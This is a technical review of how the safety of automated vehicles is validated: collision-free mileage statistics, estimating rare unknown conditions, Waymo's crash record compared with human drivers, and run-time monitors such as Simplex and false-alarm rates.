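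Many of these cases involve conflicting commands, as Leveson's followers would notice. Waymo's software weighed stopping for a school bus against clearing its path, and staying out of roadworks against avoiding another hazard. The Volvo's brake module could not choose between two braking systems, so Uber disabled one. On the 737 MAX, pilots and software gave the tail opposite commands, and the pilots knew too little about MCAS to understand why. A control diagram is a natural way to look for such conflicts, but the investigations cannot show that analysts using STPA would have found them in advance, because explaining an accident afterwards is much easier than predicting it.

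The evidence for resilience is mixed. The best support comes from Volvo's disabled braking system, which had its own way of recognising people and would probably have saved the woman in Tempe even though nobody had foreseen the sequence of changing labels. However, Volvo's engineers had designed it specifically to detect pedestrians and cyclists, so it was prepared for that kind of object. Cruise's taxi reacted to an unexpected event with a planned safe manoeuvre, but this caused most of the controversy and some of the injury.

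Human supervision, another source of resilience, failed in Tempe because the operator had stopped watching. Companies and regulators responded better in some later cases. Waymo restricted its taxis the day one drove into flood water, and California closed its freeways to them before a construction worker was hurt. Both acted on incidents that injured no one, but only after a car had entered the danger.

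## Whether the risk from unknown conditions can be measured before deployment

Investigators usually learn about a missed condition after it has caused a crash. Supporters of ISO 21448 have to show before release that the conditions missing from their list carry little risk. They can try to do this by counting a car's collisions on public roads, without identifying the missing conditions. The car meets known and unknown conditions there in their natural proportions, so the count covers both. The difficulty is how far the car has to drive and how long the result stays valid.

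### Driving without a collision

Suppose dangerous events happen at random and independently, at an average rate r per kilometre. The chance of driving a distance d without one is then e^(−rd). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, engineers choose d so that a car with a rate of exactly r would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without an event. In general,

distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate.

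For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car has to drive about three times the average distance that the limit allows between events. If the limit is one collision per 3.85 million km, it needs about 11.5 million km without a collision. (Burton and colleagues, in a 2026 work, print 11.6 million.)

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace this rule to an annex of ISO 21448. The annex uses the example of an emergency braking system that brakes needlessly, and bases the limit on how often human drivers have rear-end collisions.

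The test often fails cars that are safe enough. A car that exactly meets the limit has only a 5% chance of passing, and even one that is ten times better fails about a quarter of the time. After a failure, the engineers can't keep driving until the average looks better, because a bad car would then get extra chances to pass by luck. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the engineers must start a new test, and must first modify the car if the event was potentially severe. Engineers can plan from the beginning to allow one collision, but that raises the required distance in the example to 18.3 million km.

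The distance also depends on what engineers count. RAND, an American research institute, gives US figures for 2013 of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles and 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million. The rule then gives these requirements:

| Limit | Driving needed without an event, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
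| One collision per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km (7.2 million miles) |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour | 30 million hours (900 million miles at 30 mph) |

The last limit is the European regulatory target that Burton and McDermid mention. At 30 mph, it allows about a third as many hazardous events per mile as there are traffic deaths per mile in the United States.

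Measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, engineers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at human drivers' death rate. RAND calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 400 years to drive that far. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* suggested using 100,000 cars instead, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year. At the same speed, that fleet would need about 14 years.

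Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, found the same obstacle in critical software more than twenty years before RAND. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a common target in aviation, the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

### What an update does to the evidence

Large fleets have made some of these distances practical to drive. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet has about 4,000 cars. Running around the clock, they could drive a total of 30 million hours in about ten months.

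The result would apply only to the software version that did the driving. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If a company with 4,000 cars updated its software weekly, each version would complete at most 672,000 hours. Even that many hours without a hazardous event would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 45 times the target.

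Test kilometres driven before an update can still count as evidence afterwards. For example, if engineers change the passenger's display and can show that it has no connection to the brakes, they can keep the earlier kilometres. This is much harder to argue for a retrained neural network, because retraining it to change one response may have changed others too.

Engineers can therefore either freeze the software, which leaves known flaws on the road for months, or fix the flaws, which weakens the statistical case for safety. Fixing a serious flaw is right, but the company then needs a different argument to show that the repair did no harm elsewhere.

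The draft of ISO/TS 5083, the standard for whole automated driving systems, suggested that cars whose drivers may look away need only about as much road testing as current driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues, who quote the draft, point out that deriving the requirement as engineers do for driver assistance would give an infeasible distance. The amount the draft suggested may be sensible, but it can't support the same statistical claim.

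### Why fixing what turns up may not help

Koopman (2018) showed in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that whether a car gets safer as engineers find and fix problems depends on how the risk is spread across conditions. Manufacturers usually assume that the car will get safer.

Imagine two cars. The first has 100 dangerous conditions, and meets each of them once per million miles on average. The second has 100,000, and meets each once per billion miles. Both have the same total risk,

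100 × 10⁻⁶ = 100,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁴ events per mile,

or one event every 10,000 miles. Now let each car drive 10 million miles, and suppose the engineers perfectly fix every condition it meets.

The first car meets each condition about ten times. The chance that it has missed any particular one is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so almost no risk remains. The second car has a 99% chance of missing any particular condition. Its engineers find and fix about 995 problems, nearly ten times as many as the first car's engineers, but remove only 1% of the risk.

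Koopman made the same point with rarer conditions. In his second case, a billion miles of testing and repair raises the average distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The risk in such a case has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare conditions together account for much of it. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a panel summary, he concludes that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

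The argument shows what could happen, but whether real roads are like the second car's is an empirical question. On the slide where Koopman introduced the term "heavy tail distribution", he put a question mark after it. He has since become more confident. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* says companies have found that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole or a construction worker holding a portable sign, and the car should respond differently to each.

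He also doubts the assumption that every repair works, since retraining may fail to correct the behaviour it targets. This would make even the first car harder to fix than the calculation suggests. But engineers sometimes find a repair that covers thousands of conditions at once, such as stopping for any solid body in the road. If many of the second car's 100,000 conditions share a weakness, its risk could fall by much more than 1%.

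### Estimating the part nobody has seen

Engineers can use the Good-Turing method to estimate which of the two cars they have. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on the method during wartime code-breaking. Biologists use it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they have not yet recorded.

The estimate is very simple:

remaining rate ≈ conditions seen exactly once / miles driven.

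The expected number of conditions seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven, equals the expected rate at which conditions not yet seen will occur. If a condition occurs at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of meeting it exactly once in t miles is λt × e^(−λt). Dividing by t gives λ × e^(−λt), which is the condition's rate multiplied by the chance that the car has not met it in those t miles. Adding this up over all conditions gives the equality. Engineers can therefore estimate the rate of unseen conditions without knowing how many conditions there are or how often any one of them occurs.

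For the two cars after 10 million miles, the calculation gives:

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions at the start | 100 | 100,000 |
| Conditions met at least once | Almost all 100 | About 995 |
| Conditions met exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate of the remaining rate | Almost 0 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ per mile |
| True remaining rate | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per mile | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ per mile |

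For the second car, dividing 990 by 10 million gives the remaining 99% of the risk, even though nobody has seen the conditions that cause it. This partly answers Burton and McDermid's complaint that designers have no quantitative way to judge whether few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. The estimate gives the combined rate at which the car will meet these conditions, which matters more for safety than how many there are.

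Estimating this risk from miles already driven assumes that future miles will resemble them. An estimate from Phoenix in summer therefore does not apply to Boston in winter, or to Phoenix after electric scooters arrive.

It also assumes that engineers recognise a dangerous condition when the car meets one. This is difficult because the car often doesn't record its own mistakes. If it fails to detect a pedestrian and happens to pass a metre away, the log shows an empty road. Engineers then don't count the condition, so the estimate is too low.

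Repairs cause an error in the other direction. Once engineers have fixed the car's response to a condition, later encounters with it cause no trouble, and nobody may notice them. All the first car's conditions would then appear to have been encountered only once, and the estimate would be 10⁻⁵ per mile, about two thousand times the true remainder. To avoid this, engineers have to search the recordings for repeat encounters that went well.

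A less obvious problem is deciding when two events are the same condition. An engineer could file both Waymo's taxi that lost sight of a police officer and Uber's car that discarded a pedestrian's past positions under "the car loses track of a person it has detected". They would then be one condition seen twice, and add nothing to the estimate. Filed separately, they would be two conditions seen once each, and both would raise it. A manufacturer could therefore lower its estimate by using broad categories. The fair test is whether a single repair would have prevented both events, and engineers could agree on that rule before the count begins.

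Even with a perfect count, a short drive cannot show that a risk is extremely small. One new condition in 10 million miles gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷ per mile, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 30 mph, which is 30 times the European target. But the method could reveal that a car has a heavy tail long before anyone could rule one out.

### Learning from near misses

The distances are so large that researchers have looked for ways to reduce the driving needed. Betschinske and colleagues compare ten such methods, and acknowledge that their comparison is subjective. They find that all ten have gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

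One of the ten, also in ISO 21448, is to count a more frequent event that only sometimes leads to harm. Suppose 1 in 20 needless braking events happens with another car close behind, and 1 in 5 of those ends in a collision. A limit of one collision per 3.85 million km then allows one needless braking event per 38,500 km, which shortens the test from 11.5 million km to 115,000 km. The shorter test is only as reliable as the estimates of the two fractions. These may also change with the car, because a car that brakes more sharply will cause more collisions per event.

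Engineers can use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of a collision from less serious events. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from much shorter records. Engineers choose a continuous measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision if nobody had reacted, and collect the cases below some threshold. They then fit a standard curve to those cases and extend it to zero, the point of collision.

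Suppose a test car has 100 near misses in 100,000 km, each with less than one second to spare. The theory says that, for a suitable threshold, the chance that a case goes at least x seconds beyond it is roughly

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). With σ = 0.1 seconds and ξ = 0, the chance that a near miss becomes a collision is e⁻¹⁰, which gives one collision per 22 million km. The test has apparently measured a very rare event in 100,000 km.

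With ξ = 0.1, the estimate is one collision per million km, about 22 times as many. The typical error in ξ when it is estimated from 100 near misses is also about 0.1, so 100 near misses are too few to determine which estimate is right. More driving would reduce this error, but it would also reduce the method's advantage of needing less driving.

The method also requires collisions to be more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that follows others too closely, since it will have many close calls before it hits one. The assumption is weak for unknown conditions, because a car that cannot recognise a person kneeling beside a tyre may keep safe distances for years and then hit the first such person it meets. Betschinske and colleagues accordingly rate the validity of extreme value analysis anywhere from negative to positive.

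### Counting what engineers already believe

The zero-event rule assumes that nothing is known about a car before its first kilometre, although its makers may already have a sound design and good test results. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also states that showing a car is safe takes a long time when accident-free driving is the only evidence, but it does not address whether other evidence would shorten that time.

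Bayesian statistics can combine the two. Engineers start with a probability distribution over possible accident rates and update it as the car drives. But they have to specify the whole distribution, including its extremes, and a choice there that seems harmless can produce confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, asks for much less. The engineers state one belief, for instance that they are 90% confident the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. The method then considers every distribution consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If θ is the confidence held beforehand that the rate is at most ε, p is the limit the car has to meet, and the car has driven t hours without an event, the guaranteed confidence that it meets the limit is

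θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)).

In the least favourable case, all the good cars are exactly at ε, the most accident-prone a good car can be, and all the bad cars are just above p, where they are hardest to tell from good ones.

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, engineers who begin 90% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ reach 95% confidence in the limit after 8.3 million accident-free hours, instead of the 30 million required under the zero-event rule. If they begin only 50% confident, they need 33 million. If they believe only that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, no amount of accident-free driving increases the guaranteed confidence, because in the least favourable case good and bad cars have practically identical accident rates.

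The saving therefore depends on already being confident that the risk is well below the target, and the method provides no source for that confidence. For a fenced industrial robot, it might come from long experience with similar machines. For a car with learned perception, the engineers would have to be 90% sure that unknown conditions cause less than one event in 100 million hours, which is very close to what they were trying to show.

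The approach is still more transparent than a safety claim that mixes opinion and mileage in unstated proportions, because a regulator can ask the manufacturer to defend the 90%.

### Testing the sensors separately

BMW tried to avoid long-distance test driving by designing its Personal Pilot L3 so that engineers could test it in parts. The system lets drivers look away from the road in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's safety framework and calls the attempt to prove safety by testing only the finished car the "Approval Trap".

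Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian, so a mistake by one sensor alone can't prevent braking or cause it needlessly. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To estimate each sensor's failure probability, Werling and colleagues add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, so even the sensor with no misses gets an estimate above zero. This method follows from treating every failure probability as equally likely at the start. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

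The car fails if two or more sensors miss. If their misses are independent, the probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Engineers would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole car. Knowing how the parts fit together reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. This factor grows with the sample size, and would be about 900 if each sensor had the same small number of misses in 10,000 encounters.

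Werling and colleagues chose the numbers to explain the method, and warn that the numbers are not fully realistic. In the full framework, engineers identify scenarios in which the car could cause harm, measure how sensors and surroundings vary in each, and run large numbers of simulations with values drawn from those measurements. They then check which uncertainties affect the result most. The framework produces a risk estimate for the whole car that accounts for how often each scenario arises and how badly people would be hurt.

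This approach improves on ISO 21448, which suggests dividing a vehicle's risk limit into targets for its components but, as Werling and colleagues point out, is vague about how to do so. A company also used the approach for a car that regulators approved. The narrow design domain helped, since a motorway traffic jam contains far fewer surprises than a city street.

The factor of 100 depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently, which the example assumes only as a first step. An unlisted condition that hid a pedestrian from two sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000 would make the true risk about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that it would not appear in 1,000 encounters. The method therefore works better for ordinary sensor errors than for the unknown conditions in dispute. It also needs a car with separate parts, so it would be hard to apply to an end-to-end system.

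### Discounting a good test result

A component's test results can be misleading even when they are calculated correctly. The test images may come from streets unlike those where the system will be used, or the people who labelled them may have missed the same pedestrians as the network. Subjective logic expresses such doubts as numbers. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Uncertainty is one when there is no evidence, and evidence moves weight from it to belief and disbelief.

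In one worked example, a detector's measured recall (the share of real objects it finds) is 99.5%, above the target of 98%. Allowing for doubts about the evidence lowers the estimate to 98.76%, and its lower bound falls below the target.

A small doubt is enough to cause such a drop. If engineers assign 1.5% of the weight to uncertainty and treat that part as a coin toss, they get

0.985 × 0.995 + 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.9876.

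Adjusting for doubts about the test raises the miss rate from the measured 0.5% to 1.24%. For very reliable components, such doubts can easily add more to the estimated failure rate than the observed failures do.

An engineer has to choose the 1.5%, and another might choose 0.5% or 5%. An explicit discount is better than none because people can argue about it. But, as with defeaters in an assurance case, engineers can only discount for doubts that have occurred to them.

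### The record of driverless fleets

The best evidence for the empirical view now comes from cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police data on human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

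| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's figures imply 3 crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain this gap, because even a true average of 8.8 crashes over that distance, the top of the 95% range for a count of 3, would be 85% below the human figure. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected for human drivers. Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does. Waymo corrects for this when comparing all injuries, but not when comparing serious or pedestrian injuries, so the real gap in those two may be wider.

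An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

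These results are strong evidence against the view that unknown conditions must make such cars unacceptably dangerous. The cars drove in five urban areas, where they met conditions that no engineer had listed, and the count includes any injuries those conditions caused. A heavy tail of rare conditions may well exist, but over this distance all conditions, known and unknown, led to less than a fifth of the injuries that human drivers cause.

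Infobae reports critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. Koopman (2023) prefers an unimpaired, attentive driver in a new car as the benchmark. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Both positions are reasonable. A stricter benchmark would shrink Waymo's advantage, but it matters more for the claim that software drives better than a careful person than for whether the cars are reducing injuries now.

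### Deaths, new cities and new software

A company has no driverless miles when it first removes the driver. Waymo says that the comparison does not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before each release, using its safety framework and safety case, and later checks the judgement against the crash record. The record therefore supports Waymo's process, but only after the cars have driven among the public. A new company could not use these miles as evidence for a different car.

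Because fatal crashes are rare, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse them separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes. Koopman gives the average American rate for urban roads as 0.86 deaths per 100 million miles, at which human drivers would have caused between two and three deaths over 271 million miles. In an interview for the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he estimates that it will take about a billion miles to settle the question. He says a car could reach 300 million miles without a death, but a death the next day would undo the 95% confidence gained from that record.

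Waymo's large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, if its serious crashes are fatal about as often as those of human drivers. That may not be true of unfamiliar failures, such as driving into deep flood water. A flaw in an update could also affect thousands of cars on the same day. The zero-event rule and Waymo's confidence intervals don't account for this, because both treat crashes as independent.

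Transfer to new places is easier to test, and the evidence is fairly encouraging. Waymo's injury rate is below the human rate in all five areas, from 65% lower in Los Angeles to 90% lower in San Francisco. The IIHS results, as reported by ConsumerAffairs, vary more. They show reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% above the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small. The average across these cities would be a poor forecast for a new city.

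The human benchmark also varies by place. In the 2019 figures Koopman cites, South Carolina had 3.4 times as many deaths per mile as Massachusetts, and rural roads had almost twice as many as urban ones. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways from the human data, and none of its five areas has much snow. It therefore doesn't measure how safe the cars are on the freeways where they kept entering closed lanes, or how safe they would be in a Minnesota winter. Cars operating in more cities will also encounter more rare conditions. Koopman expects the number of problems to increase as fleets expand, even if the rate per mile stays the same.

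Better public data would make these comparisons easier for other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but others do not have to, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software, so the total understates the current version's safety if most updates were improvements, and years of good results could hide a recent harmful one. Waymo can partly address this by looking at short periods. Its fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. Human drivers would have had about 189 crashes with injuries over that distance, and at its usual rate Waymo would have had 34, so a large change for the worse would show up within one quarter. The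 expected number of deaths with human drivers is less than one, so a version will usually be out of service long before road data can show whether it was more or less likely to cause a death.

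## Whether run-time monitors can catch conditions nobody modelled

Crash statistics take months to reveal a dangerous flaw, which is too slow to help a car that has only seconds to respond to an unknown condition. Burton and McDermid's managing system can respond in time only if it detects that the situation is outside what the designers foresaw.

### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the stated limits of the operational design domain. For example, if the braking car's domain excludes heavy rain, the monitor reads the rain sensor and restricts the car when the rain exceeds the limit. Engineers can verify such rules, but the rules cover only limits that somebody stated and that the car can measure. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for a system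 that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The design domain required clear daylight, but the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles, because the images came without weather data.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags data that differs from the training data, whatever the cause. Dario and colleagues used a basic version that measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, pixel variation and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images.

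A run-time monitor can check whether an input is outside the design domain or unlike the training data, but some dangerous inputs pass both checks. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a network that reads traffic signs in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the network to learn it. The network can also fail to learn a sign that does appear in the training data, and neither check would flag that sign because nothing about it is unusual.

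Other monitors therefore look for signs of error in the network itself, such as unusual internal activity, low confidence, or objects that change label or vanish between images. A check for changing labels could have detected a problem in Tempe, where Uber's software relabelled the same woman several times in five seconds. A monitor can also compare predictions with what happens next, as *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) does for forecasts of how road users will move. This method does not need to identify the cause of an unexpected event, but it can respond only after the event has begun.

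An independent safety channel goes further. It has its own software, and preferably its own sensors, and can take control from the main system.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is the standard pattern for such a channel. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make it the run-time layer of a research agenda for machines that use large, general-purpose learned models. An advanced controller drives the car, and a simple one can do little except keep it safe. Before each command takes effect, the car goes through these steps:

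1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates every state the car could reach under that command before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the car safe from all those states, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The condition for letting the advanced controller continue is

Reach(x, u, Δt) ⊆ R,

where x is the car's present state, u the proposed command, Δt the time until the next check, and R the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the simple controller can keep the car safe. R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A car doing 50 km/h five metres from a pedestrian has hit nobody, but no controller can prevent the collision.

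Suppose the simple controller only brakes. As before, the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car at 8 m/s². For a pedestrian standing in the road at distance d, a car with speed v is in the recoverable set if

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/16.

At 50 km/h this gives 19 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car might be faster and closer by the next check, so the monitor has to switch at about 21 metres. In a variant called shielding, the monitor blocks or alters single commands, such as the acceleration, and leaves the advanced controller in charge.

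The recoverable set depends on a model of the car and the road. On a slippery surface where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 metres to stop. A monitor designed for 8 m/s² would switch to the simple controller 21 metres from the pedestrian, and the car would hit them at about 32 km/h. Designers can assume worse brakes, but then the simple controller will interrupt ordinary driving more often.

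Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a rule-based envelope of a similar kind. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car can reliably brake at b, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 13.6 metres. The rule applies whatever the front driver's reason for braking, but it does not cover a front car that hits a concrete block and stops more abruptly than B allows.

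Both methods also require the car to have detected the pedestrian or the vehicle in front. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if perception omits a pedestrian, the later reasoning can be formally correct but rest on a false description of the world. A Simplex monitor that relies on the main system's list of objects therefore doesn't protect against detection failures caused by the low sun.

### How well detectors have worked

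Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of landing approaches. The network made an error in 20.2% of them, by a strict standard that counted a badly placed outline of the runway as an error. The monitors achieved the following results, recalculated here as shares of the bad and good images:

| Monitor | Images with errors that it rejected | Good images that it rejected | Error rate in the images it accepted |
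|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Limits of the design domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Signs of network error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. (The first has another purpose, to keep the network within its agreed limits.) All three together caught about half of the errors but rejected so many good images that the rest were only slightly safer. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

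They then corrupted the images with brightness changes, noise, fog and two kinds of blur. Under heavy noise, the detector of unfamiliar inputs caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. The detector responds strongly to corruptions that change one of the four properties it checks and weakly to others.

Monitors work better when they are trained on the particular errors that matter. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor designed to predict when an object detector will miss a person. It compares the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a general image model, and treats disagreement as a warning. At a setting meant to reject 5% of the good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% with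 no monitor. Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs raised this figure only to about 65%. They scored between 52.5% and 54.3% on a measure of how reliably a monitor ranks bad images as riskier than good ones, where guessing scores 50%.

This confirms that unfamiliar conditions and dangerous conditions are different. A detector can miss a half-hidden person on an ordinary street and work well on a strange-looking one.

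The monitor helped less on kinds of images unlike those it had trained on: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. Across these kinds, the object detector found an average of 29.1% of the people without the monitor and 34.2% with it. In bad weather, the most relevant kind for a car, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for novel images too, which does not match its results.

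### Unknown to the detector, known to the researchers

Researchers chose the "unknown" conditions in all these experiments. Dario and colleagues picked the corruptions, and Zimmermann and colleagues used a published set of six image styles.

Research on driving also relies on unknown objects that somebody has chosen. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains its detector on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs, and tests it on image collections containing animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) sorts its unknown objects by how closely they resemble the known ones. This makes the difficulty of the test clearer, but somebody still has to select the objects.

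In robotics, *SAFE* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) test whether a detector can predict failures in tasks it has never seen. *FailureSpot* trains its detector on three manipulation tasks and holds back seven others from the same collection. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains its detector with deliberately altered versions of a task. These are fair tests of generalisation, but a held-back task from the same collection is much closer to the training tasks than fresh concrete is to an ordinary road.

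Even this separation can fail. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes tests in which the supposedly unknown class was already in the data used to fit the detector. In one case the detector scored 0.326, worse than guessing, and 0.911 after the researchers properly removed the class. Their test for this problem flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, and they had expected that pair to be intrinsically hard. Most published benchmarks therefore seem sound in this respect.

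Some robot studies offer a mathematical guarantee about false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) records the highest warning score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the alarm threshold at the highest of these scores. If a new successful run is like the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. This reasoning fails if conditions have changed, and it gives no lower limit on how many failures the detector will catch. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that such a limit would require data on failures, which its method deliberately does not use.

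The surgical study tested its detector on failure modes the researchers had listed, with 20 failed runs of each in simulation. Like fault injection, this provides useful evidence about those modes. A stricter test for cars would be to run an old detector on recordings of later incidents that surprised everyone, such as the Waymo taxi at the flooded road, because nobody would have chosen those conditions for the test.

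### One real alarm in 530

Suppose, generously, that a detector catches 95% of unmodelled conditions and raises a false alarm in only 5% of ordinary minutes. If 1 minute of driving in 10,000 contains an unmodelled condition, then 10,000 minutes, or about a week of continuous driving, will produce on average

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real alarms
- 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms.

About 1 alarm in 530 is real, and the car has three false alarms an hour.

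Laboratory tests hide this problem because failures are common in them. The three robot controllers in *FailureSpot* failed in 18.6%, 38.6% and 46.2% of their attempts. At a failure rate of 18.6%, 81% of the same hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct. Its alarms would be correct less often on the road only because failures are much rarer there.

Published false-alarm rates should also be given per unit of time. Zimmermann and colleagues give theirs per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 5% rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, although many would come in clusters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets each detector to catch 95% of anomalies and then compares false-alarm rates, which is more informative than a general score. At that setting, a detector no better than chance would have a false-alarm rate of about 95%.

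Whether the car should stop at each alarm depends on how much harm needless stops do. In the earlier illustration of needless braking, another car was close behind in 1 event in 20, and 1 in 5 of those events ended in a collision. At those rates, 500 needless hard stops would cause about five collisions. Over the same period, the detector could prevent at most 0.95 collisions, even if every unmodelled condition would otherwise have led to one.

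If the car instead slows down slightly, and this causes a collision only once in 100,000 times, the 500 false alarms cause 0.005 collisions. The detector is then worthwhile if slowing down prevents a collision in more than about 1 in 190 of the unmodelled conditions it catches. This is a good argument for reducing speed in steps and making a full stop the last step, although a slight slowdown also gives less protection to a person in front of the car.

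Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for the signal to persist. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* treats this as an explicit trade-off between false alarms and delay. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 14 metres during each second of waiting.

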